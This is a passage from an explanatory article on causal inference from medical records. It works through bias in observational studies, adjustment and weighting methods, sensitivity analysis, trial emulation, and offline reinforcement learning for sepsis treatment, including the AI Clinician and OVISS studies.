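| Assignment | Random | The doctor's choice |
| Follow-up | From admission to day 30 | The same |
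| Outcome | Death from any cause | Hospital records linked to a death register |
| Causal contrast | Risk of death if everyone gets the drug, compared with no one | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the two groups | Compare them after adjusting for severity |

According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, the only unavoidable difference between an observational analysis and a trial is how patients come to be treated. Many observational analyses also differ from trials in avoidable ways. Suppose that doctors give a useless drug on the third day of a hospital stay. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die in the first two days, and doctors give the drug to half of the 900 survivors. Fifty patients in each half then die. An analyst who counts deaths from admission would find that 50 of 450 patients died with the drug (11%) and 150 of 550 died without it (27%),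 because the untreated group includes the 100 early deaths.

The drug appears to save lives because patients had to survive two days to receive it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A trial would have assigned the treatment on day 3 and counted deaths from then on. Analyzing the records the same way gives a death rate of 11% in both groups.

Errors of this kind are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design. Such errors can also change a study's conclusion. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study of when to start dialysis that emulated an existing trial and, like the trial, found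 almost no difference in mortality. Conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

Researchers who follow a reporting checklist called TARGET state each component of the protocol and how they imitated it, so readers can look for such errors themselves. But *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using the checklist to score a study's quality.

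### From the graph to a formula

The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to both the drug and death, and an arrow from the drug to death. A back-door path is a route between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action. Here there is one, drug ← severity → death. Adjusting for a set of variables C removes the confounding if C blocks every back-door path and contains no effects of the action. The back-door formula then gives the probability of outcome Y under action a:

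P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Y | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

If everyone gets the drug, the risk of death is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If no one does, it is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. The drug prevents seven deaths per 100 patients, and the risk ratio is 15/22, or 0.68. The crude comparison went wrong because 75% of the patients who got the drug were severely ill, compared with 17% of those who didn't. The formula calculates both risks for the same mix of patients, 40% of them severely ill.

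The formula depends on three assumptions. Write Y(a) for the outcome a patient would have if doctors took action a.

- No unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same C, the action taken is independent of Y(a). Doctors may favour severe cases, but among equally severe patients they must not favour those likely to recover, unless C also records the reason.
- Overlap: every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each action. If doctors had given the drug to all 400 severe patients, no record would show how such patients fare without it.
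- Consistency: a patient who received action a has the outcome Y(a). This fails if "the drug" covers several very different doses, or if treating one patient stops the infection from spreading to another.

Identification means showing that such assumptions turn the causal question into one the data can answer. Here it takes three lines:

P(Y(a)) = Σ_c P(Y(a) | C = c) P(C = c)

= Σ_c P(Y(a) | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

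= Σ_c P(Y | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

The second line requires no unmeasured confounding, and the third requires consistency. Overlap guarantees that there are patients from whom to estimate the terms in the second line. An analyst can check overlap by counting cases, and the pneumonia database would have failed this check.

Adjusting for an effect of the drug, such as a later stay in intensive care, could hide part of its benefit, just as adjusting for respiratory disease hid part of the harm from smoking. Repeated decisions make this harder to avoid, because a patient's condition on day 2 can be both a result of the first dose and a reason for the second.

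### Weighting the patients

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer in a different way. The analyst first estimates each patient's propensity score, the probability of getting the drug, e(C) = P(A = 1 | C). This probability is 300/400 = 0.75 for severe patients and 100/600 = 1/6 for mild ones. The analyst then weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received.

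Each severe patient who got the drug counts as 1.33 patients, and each mild one counts as six. The 90 deaths among severe patients become 120 and the 5 among mild patients become 30, which makes 150 deaths in a weighted group of 1,000, or 15%. For patients who didn't get the drug, the weights are 4 for severe cases and 1.2 for mild ones, so the 40 and 50 deaths become 160 and 60, which makes 220 deaths in 1,000, or 22%.

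The two methods agree exactly here because both treat the severity groups separately. With dozens of variables, an analyst has to model the outcome or the propensity score, and the answers can differ. Weighting also makes poor overlap easy to see. One more death among the mild patients who got the drug would raise the 15% to 15.6%. If only 1% of mild patients had received the drug, each of them would count as 100 people, and the estimate would depend on the outcomes of about six patients.

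### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment. It gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. For the risk of death with the drug, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ [m₁(xᵢ) + Aᵢ (Yᵢ − m₁(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)]

where m₁(x) is the predicted risk with the drug for a patient with features x, and A is 1 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the others. The first term averages the predictions over everyone. The second corrects them, using the weighted errors among patients who received the drug.

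Suppose the outcome model leaves out severity and predicts a 23.75% death rate for everyone, but the propensity scores are correct. Among severe patients given the drug, the model predicts 71.25 deaths, and 90 occurred. This excess of 18.75 becomes 25 after weighting by 1.33. Among mild patients given the drug, the model predicts 23.75 deaths, and 5 occurred. This shortfall of 18.75 becomes 112.5 after weighting by six. The correction is (25 − 112.5)/1,000, or −8.75 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 23.75% to 15%.

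Suppose the outcome model is right, but the propensity model gives everyone a 40% chance of getting the drug. The prediction errors within each severity group add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate, which is again 15%. When both models ignore severity, the estimate is 23.75%, the same as the crude rate. The method therefore needs only one of the two models to handle the recorded confounders correctly, but it can't adjust for severity if the records leave it out.

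### Double machine learning

With many confounders and no idea how they combine, an analyst might fit both models with flexible methods such as boosted trees or neural networks. These methods deliberately smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which can bias an effect calculated directly from them. They may also memorise some of the noise anyway. Double machine learning reduces both problems, and Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, show how to apply it to average treatment effects:

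1. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, fit a model of the outcome under each action and a model of the propensity score.
3. Use these models to calculate a doubly robust score for each case in the part set aside. The score is the bracketed term above minus the matching term for no treatment.
4. Repeat until every case has a score. The average score estimates the effect, and the spread of the scores gives its standard error.

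Setting cases aside is called cross-fitting. It ensures that the prediction for each patient comes from a network that wasn't trained on that patient's record. If the network had memorised that a certain patient died, its prediction error for that patient would be close to zero, and the correction would miss a real mistake.

The doubly robust score has a further property called Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in either model have almost no effect on the estimate. If m̂₁ and ê are the fitted models, the bias in the estimated risk with the drug is

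E[(m̂₁ − m₁)(ê − e) / ê]

so the two errors multiply. If the predicted risks are off by five percentage points and the propensity scores by a tenth of their value, the bias is at most half a percentage point. Flexible methods learn slowly, so their errors shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error as data accumulate. But if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), which is the rate for sampling error. That is why, as *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) explains, the final estimate can still have a valid confidence interval.

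With flexible learners, the analyst doesn't have to guess the shape of each relation, which helps when there are 100 recorded confounders. However, these learners can't supply a confounder that nobody recorded, or an outcome for a treatment that some patients never receive, and neither can models pretrained to estimate effects. They also don't identify which variables are effects of the treatment and should be left out. They can make an overlap problem more visible, because a model that predicts the doctors' choices almost perfectly produces propensity scores near 0 and 1, and therefore very large weights.

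### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

In the hospital's case, the estimate of seven lives per 100 patients assumes that severity is the only confounder. Doctors might also have withheld the drug from frail patients, in which case those who got it would have done better anyway. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure of how much confounding of this kind a result can withstand. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is

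E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts it. The inverse of 0.68 is 1.47, so E = 1.47 + √(1.47 × 0.47), or about 2.3. To explain the whole apparent benefit, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of at least 2.3 each, after adjustment for severity. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

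This follows from a limit on how far a hidden factor can change a risk ratio. If the factor raises the risk of death at most R₁-fold, and is at most R₂ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, it can change the ratio by a factor of no more than

B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

With both equal to 2.3, B is 1.47, just enough to move 0.68 to 1.

We can judge whether 2.3 is large by comparing it with the associations for severity. Severe illness was 4.5 times as common among patients who got the drug, and severe patients were four to six times as likely to die as mild ones given the same treatment. A hidden factor with associations only about half as large could therefore be enough to explain away the drug's apparent benefit. That isn't very reassuring, although the E-value describes a worst case. Frailty would produce that worst case only if every patient who did not get the drug were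 frail. If 23% of them were frail, compared with 10% of those who got it, and frailty raised the risk of death 2.3-fold, the corrected risk ratio would be about 0.78, and the drug would still look useful.

The hospital's risk ratio is also uncertain because of chance, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.91. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the interval nearest 1, and here that E-value is only 1.4.

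VanderWeele and Ding give examples of stronger and weaker evidence. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as babies who were exclusively breastfed. The E-values are 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence interval, so an overlooked factor such as smoking would need very strong associations to explain the result. For breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio is 0.80 and the E-values are 1.8 and 1.4. They think a confounder of strength 1.4 is plausible in that case. By that standard, the hospital has some evidence that the drug works, but an unrecorded difference of ordinary size could make the result inconclusive.

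An E-value also depends on what the study has already adjusted for, and it does not cover wrong labels, missing data or selection bias.

### When the confounder is known to be missing

If doctors act on something the records leave out, adjustment won't work, but an instrumental variable might. An instrumental variable influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. The near-random assignment of judges in the bail study came close to meeting these conditions.

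Suppose that the hospital's duty rota assigns patients to doctors in the same haphazard way. Half the patients see doctors who prescribe the drug to 50% of them, and 17.8% of these patients die. The other half see doctors who prescribe it to 30%, and 19.2% die. The estimated effect is the difference in deaths divided by the difference in treatment:

(17.8% − 19.2%) / (50% − 30%) = −7 percentage points

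The analyst doesn't need to know how ill anyone was. But the estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see, and it assumes that no patient would get the drug only from the more reluctant doctors. It is also imprecise. With 500 patients in each half, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −31 to +17 points. If the doctors who prescribe the drug more often also provide better care in other ways, the estimate is wrong.

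Without an instrument, an analyst can report bounds on the drug's effect. In the records, 95 of the 400 patients who received the drug died, as did 90 of the 600 who didn't. If all 1,000 had received it, between 95 and 695 would have died, because the records don't show how many of the 600 untreated patients would have died on the drug. If none had received it, between 90 and 490 would have died. The effect is therefore between 39.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients and 60.5 more.

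A believable assumption can narrow this range considerably. Suppose that doctors gave the drug to patients who, on average, would be at least as likely to die as the others if both groups received the same treatment, whichever treatment that was. Then the drug causes at most the 8.75 extra deaths per 100 patients found in the crude comparison. The range still includes both benefit and harm, but its upper end now depends on a claim about prescribing habits that doctors can discuss.

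### Where the graph comes from

These methods all start from a causal graph, or at least from beliefs that a graph could express. The same table can support opposite decisions under different graphs. If the hospital had recorded severity on day 3, and the drug had made some patients severely ill, severity would be a step on the way from the drug to death, and adjusting for it would be a mistake. If nothing confounded the comparison, the crude difference would be the drug's effect, 8.75 extra deaths per 100 patients. We can tell which graph applies from the date on which doctors assessed severity, but not from the counts alone.

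Most graphs therefore come from dates, earlier research and people who know how the decisions were made. Causal discovery algorithms try to work out a graph from the data. The constraint-based kind, of which the best known is the PC algorithm of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or among cases with the same values of some other variables.
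3. Look for variables X and Y that have no line between them but are both connected to M. If X and Y became independent without holding M fixed, M must be a common effect, so point both arrows at M.
4. Direct any remaining line if only one direction avoids a cycle or another common effect that the tests would have revealed.

The algorithm assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, and that effects never cancel out so exactly that they make connected variables look independent. Even with unlimited data, it may leave some arrows undirected. The chains X → M → Y and X ← M ← Y and the common cause X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are independent once M is fixed, and imply nothing else that a test could detect. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of unconnected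 variables. In the hospital's data, severity, the drug and death are all associated with one another, however the analyst groups the cases, so the algorithm removes no lines and all six ways of directing the arrows without a cycle remain possible.

Measurement error can make the algorithm keep a line that shouldn't be there. Suppose X affects Y only through M, and each link has a correlation of 0.8. Holding M fixed reduces the correlation between X and Y from 0.64 to zero, so the algorithm correctly removes the line between them. But if half the variation in the recorded M is measurement error, holding the recorded M fixed reduces the correlation only to 0.47, and the algorithm keeps the line. A hidden common cause can also create a false line. Related algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden causes but leave more of the graph undecided.

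Algorithms that test for correlations tend to remove real lines when the sample is small. With 100 cases, a standard test misses a true correlation of 0.15 about two times in three, and each wrong removal affects the later steps. Problems like these may partly explain why the discovery algorithms in Nastl and Hardt's study did so poorly.

A better use for these tests is to check a graph that experts have drawn. If their graph implies that two variables are independent but a large dataset shows a clear association, something in the graph or the measurements is wrong.

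### How often records reproduce a trial's result

The most direct evidence comes from questions that a randomised trial has also answered. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. The researchers compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another, matched them by propensity score to balance more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before looking at the outcomes. They chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders could be measured in the claims, so the project tested the approach under favourable conditions.

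After RCT-DUPLICATE ended, its researchers classified half of the emulations as close to the trial's design and half as less close. Wang, Tang and colleagues later applied the same criteria to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including most of the pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

| | Pairs | Correlation between the two estimates | Emulation's estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | Difference small enough to be chance |
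|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| Closer emulations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| Less close emulations | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| Closer emulations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

In RCT-DUPLICATE, the emulation and the trial also led to the same statistical conclusion in 75% of pairs (94% for the closer emulations and 56% for the others). These matches include some pairs in which the emulation met the trial's standard for "no worse" but also suggested that the drug was better. The correlation of 0.82 is sensitive to unusual pairs, and removing one or two of them could lower it to 0.44 or raise it to 0.86.

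Adjustment usually brought the estimate closer to the trial's result. Of the 29 pairs with a single pooled ratio to compare, the adjusted estimate was closer than the crude one in 21, further away in seven, and equally close in one. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning that cardiovascular events occurred at 87% of the rate in the comparison group. The estimate from claims was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after it. In SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial, the drug had no effect, with a ratio of 1.00, but adjustment only moved the claims estimate from 0.65 to 0.81. The comparison group in the claims was taking much cheaper, older drugs, and the researchers expected the groups to differ in wealth, which claims record poorly.

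Some disagreements between trials and claims data may have had little to do with confounding. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the adjusted claims data gave 1.13, a significant result in the opposite direction. Patients had to stop their existing treatment when the trial began, which ordinary practice does not require.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, found that three such differences could account for most of the disagreement beyond chance: stopping a previous treatment, starting the drug in hospital, where claims do not record it, and effects that take a long time to appear. They chose these three by comparing 1,024 statistical models on only 29 pairs, so the explanation needs confirmation. The 2026 review also linked delayed effects to poorer agreement,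 but not stopping a previous treatment.

In the 2026 review, the emulations' ratios were 3% lower than the trials' overall, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two estimates differed by 20% or more in 41% of pairs, so a hospital deciding about one drug can't rely on the small overall difference. Emulations based on claims alone gave ratios about 11% lower than the trials, which would make a protective drug look better than it is. A correction in July 2026 fixed errors in the review's data and changed the main results only slightly.

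The review found no sign that elaborate statistics improved agreement with trials, as simple matching and doubly robust methods both gave estimates close to the trial results. A study's design and the quality of its outcome data seem to matter more.

Researchers nearly always knew the trial's result before they emulated it, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so unsuccessful attempts may have gone unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues mention a less favorable comparison by Lars Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 questions on which observational studies had appeared before the trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the mortality benefits. Part of the error may have come from poor design, since they were not explicit trial emulations, but they were done without a trial result to consult, as any study must be when no trial exists. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted two trials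 before their results were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials. One was easy to match because the trial's own interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79.

### The assumption that no one can test

Critics object that the approach depends on the absence of unmeasured confounding, which the records can never confirm. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* points out that a database may lack known confounders, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" overstates how closely such data can resemble a trial, since they cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

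The objection is correct, and VanderWeele and Ding make the same point. Defenders reply that researchers can reduce the problem. An E-value replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a question that doctors can debate, such as whether frailty could be more than twice as common among untreated patients. A negative control, which is an outcome that the suspected confounders affect but the treatment cannot, provides a partial test. If patients who got the hospital's drug also had fewer hip fractures after adjustment for severity, doctors had probably given it to sturdier people.

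RCT-DUPLICATE examined 35 control outcomes for which earlier work suggested either no difference or a difference in a known direction, and 83% came out as expected. One exception was hospital admission for pneumonia in a comparison of two drugs that prevent blood clots. The drugs should have made no difference, but the hazard ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.95. The main result of that emulation still agreed with the trial, as did the main results of four of the other five emulations with an unexpected control result. The emulation of the IMPACT trial passed its control test, although its main result disagreed with the trial more than in any other pair. A failed control is therefore a good reason to look for a confounder, but a successful one can't rule out confounding that affects only the main outcome, or reveal that the emulation addresses a different question from the trial.

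## Learning a decision policy from past decisions

The hospital's drug involved one decision per patient. In intensive care, doctors decide again every few hours, and each decision depends on how the patient responded to the last one. In sepsis, the most studied example, doctors may spend days adjusting fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives two reasons for using reinforcement learning here instead of ordinary prediction. The medical literature does not settle which treatment is best, so there are no correct answers to train a model on, and the benefit of a dose may appear only much later.

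Researchers can't let a program experiment on these patients, so they turn to offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past decisions. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding must then hold at every step. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, state it roughly as

(future rewards and states under any sequence of actions) ⟂ Aₜ | Hₜ

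where Aₜ is the action at step t and Hₜ is the recorded history up to that point. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to anything else that affects what happens next. A longer stay gives doctors more chances to act on something that nobody wrote down.

### Why Q-learning overrates rare actions

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward if the decision-maker takes action a in state s and makes the best choice at every later step. These values satisfy

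Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. To learn from records, a developer starts with a rough guess of Q, calculates r + γ max Q for every recorded step, fits a model that predicts this number from s and a, and repeats the process with the new model. The learned policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

The maximum in the formula favours actions that look good by luck. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 1,000 patients in some state, and 80% survived. They gave treatment B to only five, and its true survival rate is 70%. There is a 17% chance that all five survived, in which case B looks perfect and the policy chooses it. If doctors had tried 20 such treatments on five patients each, the chance that at least one would look perfect is about 97%.

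A program that learns by acting would use B again, observe some deaths and lower its estimate, but this correction is impossible with fixed records. The error also inflates the value of any earlier state that leads to this one. If nobody took a particular action in a given state, a neural network still estimates that action's value by extrapolating from other cases, and taking the maximum selects the estimates that happen to be too high.

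### Pessimistic corrections

Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of an action when the records contain little evidence about it. A simple version ranks treatments by the lower end of a confidence interval for the survival rate. With a one-sided 95% limit, the lower end is 78% for A and 55% for B, even if all five of B's patients survived, so the policy chooses A.

Batch-constrained Q-learning, from Scott Fujimoto and colleagues, instead limits the choice to actions that resemble the recorded ones. In a version for a short list of actions, the developer estimates how often doctors took each action in a state and excludes any they took less than a set fraction as often as the most common one. With a threshold of 30%, the policy couldn't choose B, because doctors gave it only 0.5% as often as A.

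Conservative Q-learning, from Aviral Kumar and colleagues, changes the training objective:

α E[ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a_rec) − y)²]

Here a_rec is the recorded action, and y is the usual target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first term lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest ones, and raises the value of the action that the doctor took. A larger α keeps the policy closer to what the doctors did. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the method does not overestimate the learned policy's average value.

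A drawback of pessimism is that these methods would tend to reject B, even if it were the better treatment, until doctors had used it more often.

Pessimism also doesn't correct for confounding. Suppose the hospital in the drug example had never recorded severity. Of the 400 patients who got the drug, 76% survived, compared with 85% of the 600 who did not. Both groups are large, so the lower limits are less than four percentage points below the raw rates, and the drug still looks worse. A pessimistic method would withhold the drug, although the drug prevents seven deaths per 100 patients. With a million patients, the limits would be closer to the raw rates, but the method would make the same mistake. The proof for conservative Q-learning doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the action and the result. *Transportable Offline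 Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) treats thin data and hidden confounders as separate problems and uses pessimism only for the first.

### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data that a different policy produced. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. If π is the new policy and b(a | s) is the probability that doctors took action a in state s, then patient i has the weight

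ρᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

and the estimated value of the policy is (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the patient's total reward. With a single decision, this is the inverse-probability weighting used for the hospital's drug.

As the number of steps grows, the weights become so large that the estimate depends on very few patients. Suppose the new policy names one action in each state, and doctors choose that action half the time. After ten steps, the chance that a patient's treatment has matched the policy throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 patients, that leaves about ten, and the estimate gives each of them a weight of 1,024 and ignores the other 9,990. If eight of the ten survived, the estimated survival rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. After 20 steps, there would probably be no patient whose treatment had matched the policy throughout.

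The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as a survival rate of 123% if 12 patients happened to follow the policy and all survived. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n. Its estimates vary less from sample to sample, but they are biased when few patients follow the policy. With only one such patient, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Researchers often report the effective sample size, (Σρᵢ)² / Σρᵢ², which is ten in the first example.

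Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It works like Q-learning, but it replaces the best next action with the one the new policy would take:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′)]

Suppose the policy gives a drug on both days of a two-day stay. In the records, 70% of patients who got the drug on day 1 were stable on day 2. Among patients who got it on day 2, 90% of the stable ones and 60% of the unstable ones survived. The method first assigns values of 0.9 to the stable state and 0.6 to the unstable state on day 2, then calculates the value for day 1 as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The day 2 figures can include patients who did not get the drug on day 1, so the method can use far more of the records.

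In exchange, it assumes that a stable patient on day 2 has the same prospects whatever happened on day 1. If the first dose damages the kidneys and the recorded state leaves out kidney function, 81% is too high. The fitted model may also be wrong about actions that doctors rarely took. Developers should run the evaluation on patients whose records they didn't use to choose the policy, since otherwise the lucky results that led them to choose it will also inflate its estimated performance.

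The values that Q-learning assigns to its own policy are a poor substitute for a separate evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared them with fitted Q-evaluation on the records of Korean stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the Q-learning values were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The true values are unknown, but the maximum that Q-learning takes over actions would be expected to inflate its estimates. Rhee also cites 2021 work by Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with their true order, compared with less than 0.3 for Q-learning's own values. Importance sampling was no use for the stroke records because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients.

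A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches, as it does for a single treatment. With V(s) as the value of state s under the new policy and ρ₁:ₜ as the product of the weights up to step t, it averages

V(s₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ₁:ₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

over the patients. When few patients follow the policy, the correction term becomes as noisy as importance sampling.

### The AI Clinician

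The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They divided about 17,000 intensive care stays from one US database into four-hour steps, then sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations. On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Using weighted importance sampling on about 79,000 stays from a second database, they estimated that the policy had a higher value than the doctors' decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

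The second finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Omer Gottesman and colleagues had warned in 2018, policies with no medical merit can produce the same pattern. If a policy were never to give vasopressors, for example, the patients whose treatment matched it would be those whose doctors saw no need for the drug. They would die least often because they were the least ill.

Long sequences are a problem for the importance sampling estimate. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, fewer than one patient in 79,000 would be expected to receive treatment that matched the policy at all 18 four-hour steps of a 72-hour stay. The 750 groups could also add confounding. Two patients in the same group may differ in ways that their doctors could see, and if the sicker one gets the higher dose, the drug will look harmful even though the original file recorded the difference.

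In 2024, Zhiyao Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations of this general approach on a public sepsis dataset and found that the results depended heavily on the evaluation method, the reward and the definition of states and actions. Under some choices, random policies scored higher than learned ones. A researcher who tried only one set of choices could easily have reported an improvement that would have disappeared under another, though this doesn't prove that the AI Clinician's recommendations are bad.

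### Measurements from after the decision

Dividing a stay into fixed windows can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 from 8 am until 9 am, when a doctor starts a vasopressor, and 70 from then until noon. If the developer describes the window from 8 am to noon by its average pressure and total dose, the record shows a patient with a pressure of 66 who received the drug. But the pressure is 55 at 8 am, when someone has to decide whether to give the drug.

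Because of this mistake, the learning method misses the drug's benefit. Patients whose pressure averaged 55 over the whole window either did not get the drug or did not respond to it. The drug will therefore seem useless for patients recorded with very low pressure, who are the most likely to need it. This is a form of leakage, and off-policy evaluation on the same windows can't reveal it because the evaluation contains the same error. Tang and colleagues discussed this misalignment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

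The fix is to build each state only from measurements taken before the window in which the action occurs. A smaller problem remains. If the pressure drops at 10 am and the doctor responds at 10.30, the state from 8 am doesn't contain the reason for the treatment, so the drop is a hidden confounder. Shorter windows reduce this confounding but add steps, and importance sampling becomes unusable when there are too many. A 72-hour stay has 18 steps with four-hour windows and 72 with one-hour windows.

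Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several step lengths. Steps of one or two hours produced better and more stable policies than the conventional four, although the pattern depended on how the policies were trained. Even correctly ordered windows may not match practice, because clinicians make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that policies trained on a fixed schedule could adapt poorly to any other schedule, and that evaluation on records divided in the same way did not detect this.

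### When to start vasopressin

A more recent sepsis study makes a stronger case. Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. No randomised trial has established when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to derive a rule for deciding each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

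They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug slightly earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on about half as much norepinephrine. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. A smaller test on 628 held-out patients from the Californian hospitals was inconclusive, with a difference of 15 points and an interval from −48 to 129.

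In a second analysis, which weighted for the recorded reasons behind each hourly decision, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when the treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate (a marker of poor oxygen supply) exceeds a fixed level, were associated with significantly higher odds of death than the doctors' decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran tests that should show no effect. In one, they found no significant association between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour.

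This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had. The decision is narrower, the patients in the main test came from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the analysis of deaths doesn't depend on the reward. But it still depends on the assumption that the records contain the reasons doctors started vasopressin when they did. The data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. The E-value is 1.46, so a hidden factor fairly modestly linked to both agreement with the rule and death could explain the result. For the end of the interval nearest 1, the E-value is about 1.3. When the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit for one group of hospitals, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

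The result also depends on choices with no obviously right answer. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1.

The reward weights are hard to defend on medical grounds. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care clinicians, notes that the reward gave one point for each hour of survival in intensive care and subtracted 20 points for death. A patient who recovered enough to leave after 24 hours would therefore score the same as one who died after 44 hours. *ABC'S of AI* adds that small rewards, such as the one for a lower dose of norepinephrine, can build up over many hours and influence the policy too much.

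The Bottom Line also objects that the learning method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. This matters because the rule would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as doctors did. Of the patients who received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, only 14% started it in the hour the rule recommended. Much of the estimated benefit may therefore depend on relatively few patients with large weights.

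Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on patients, and they say bedside use would first require randomised trials. Earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis showed no significant reduction in deaths, according to the Bottom Line review, but they did not test this rule. OVISS is a good reason to run such a trial, but not yet to change treatment.

### A gain that depended on the reward

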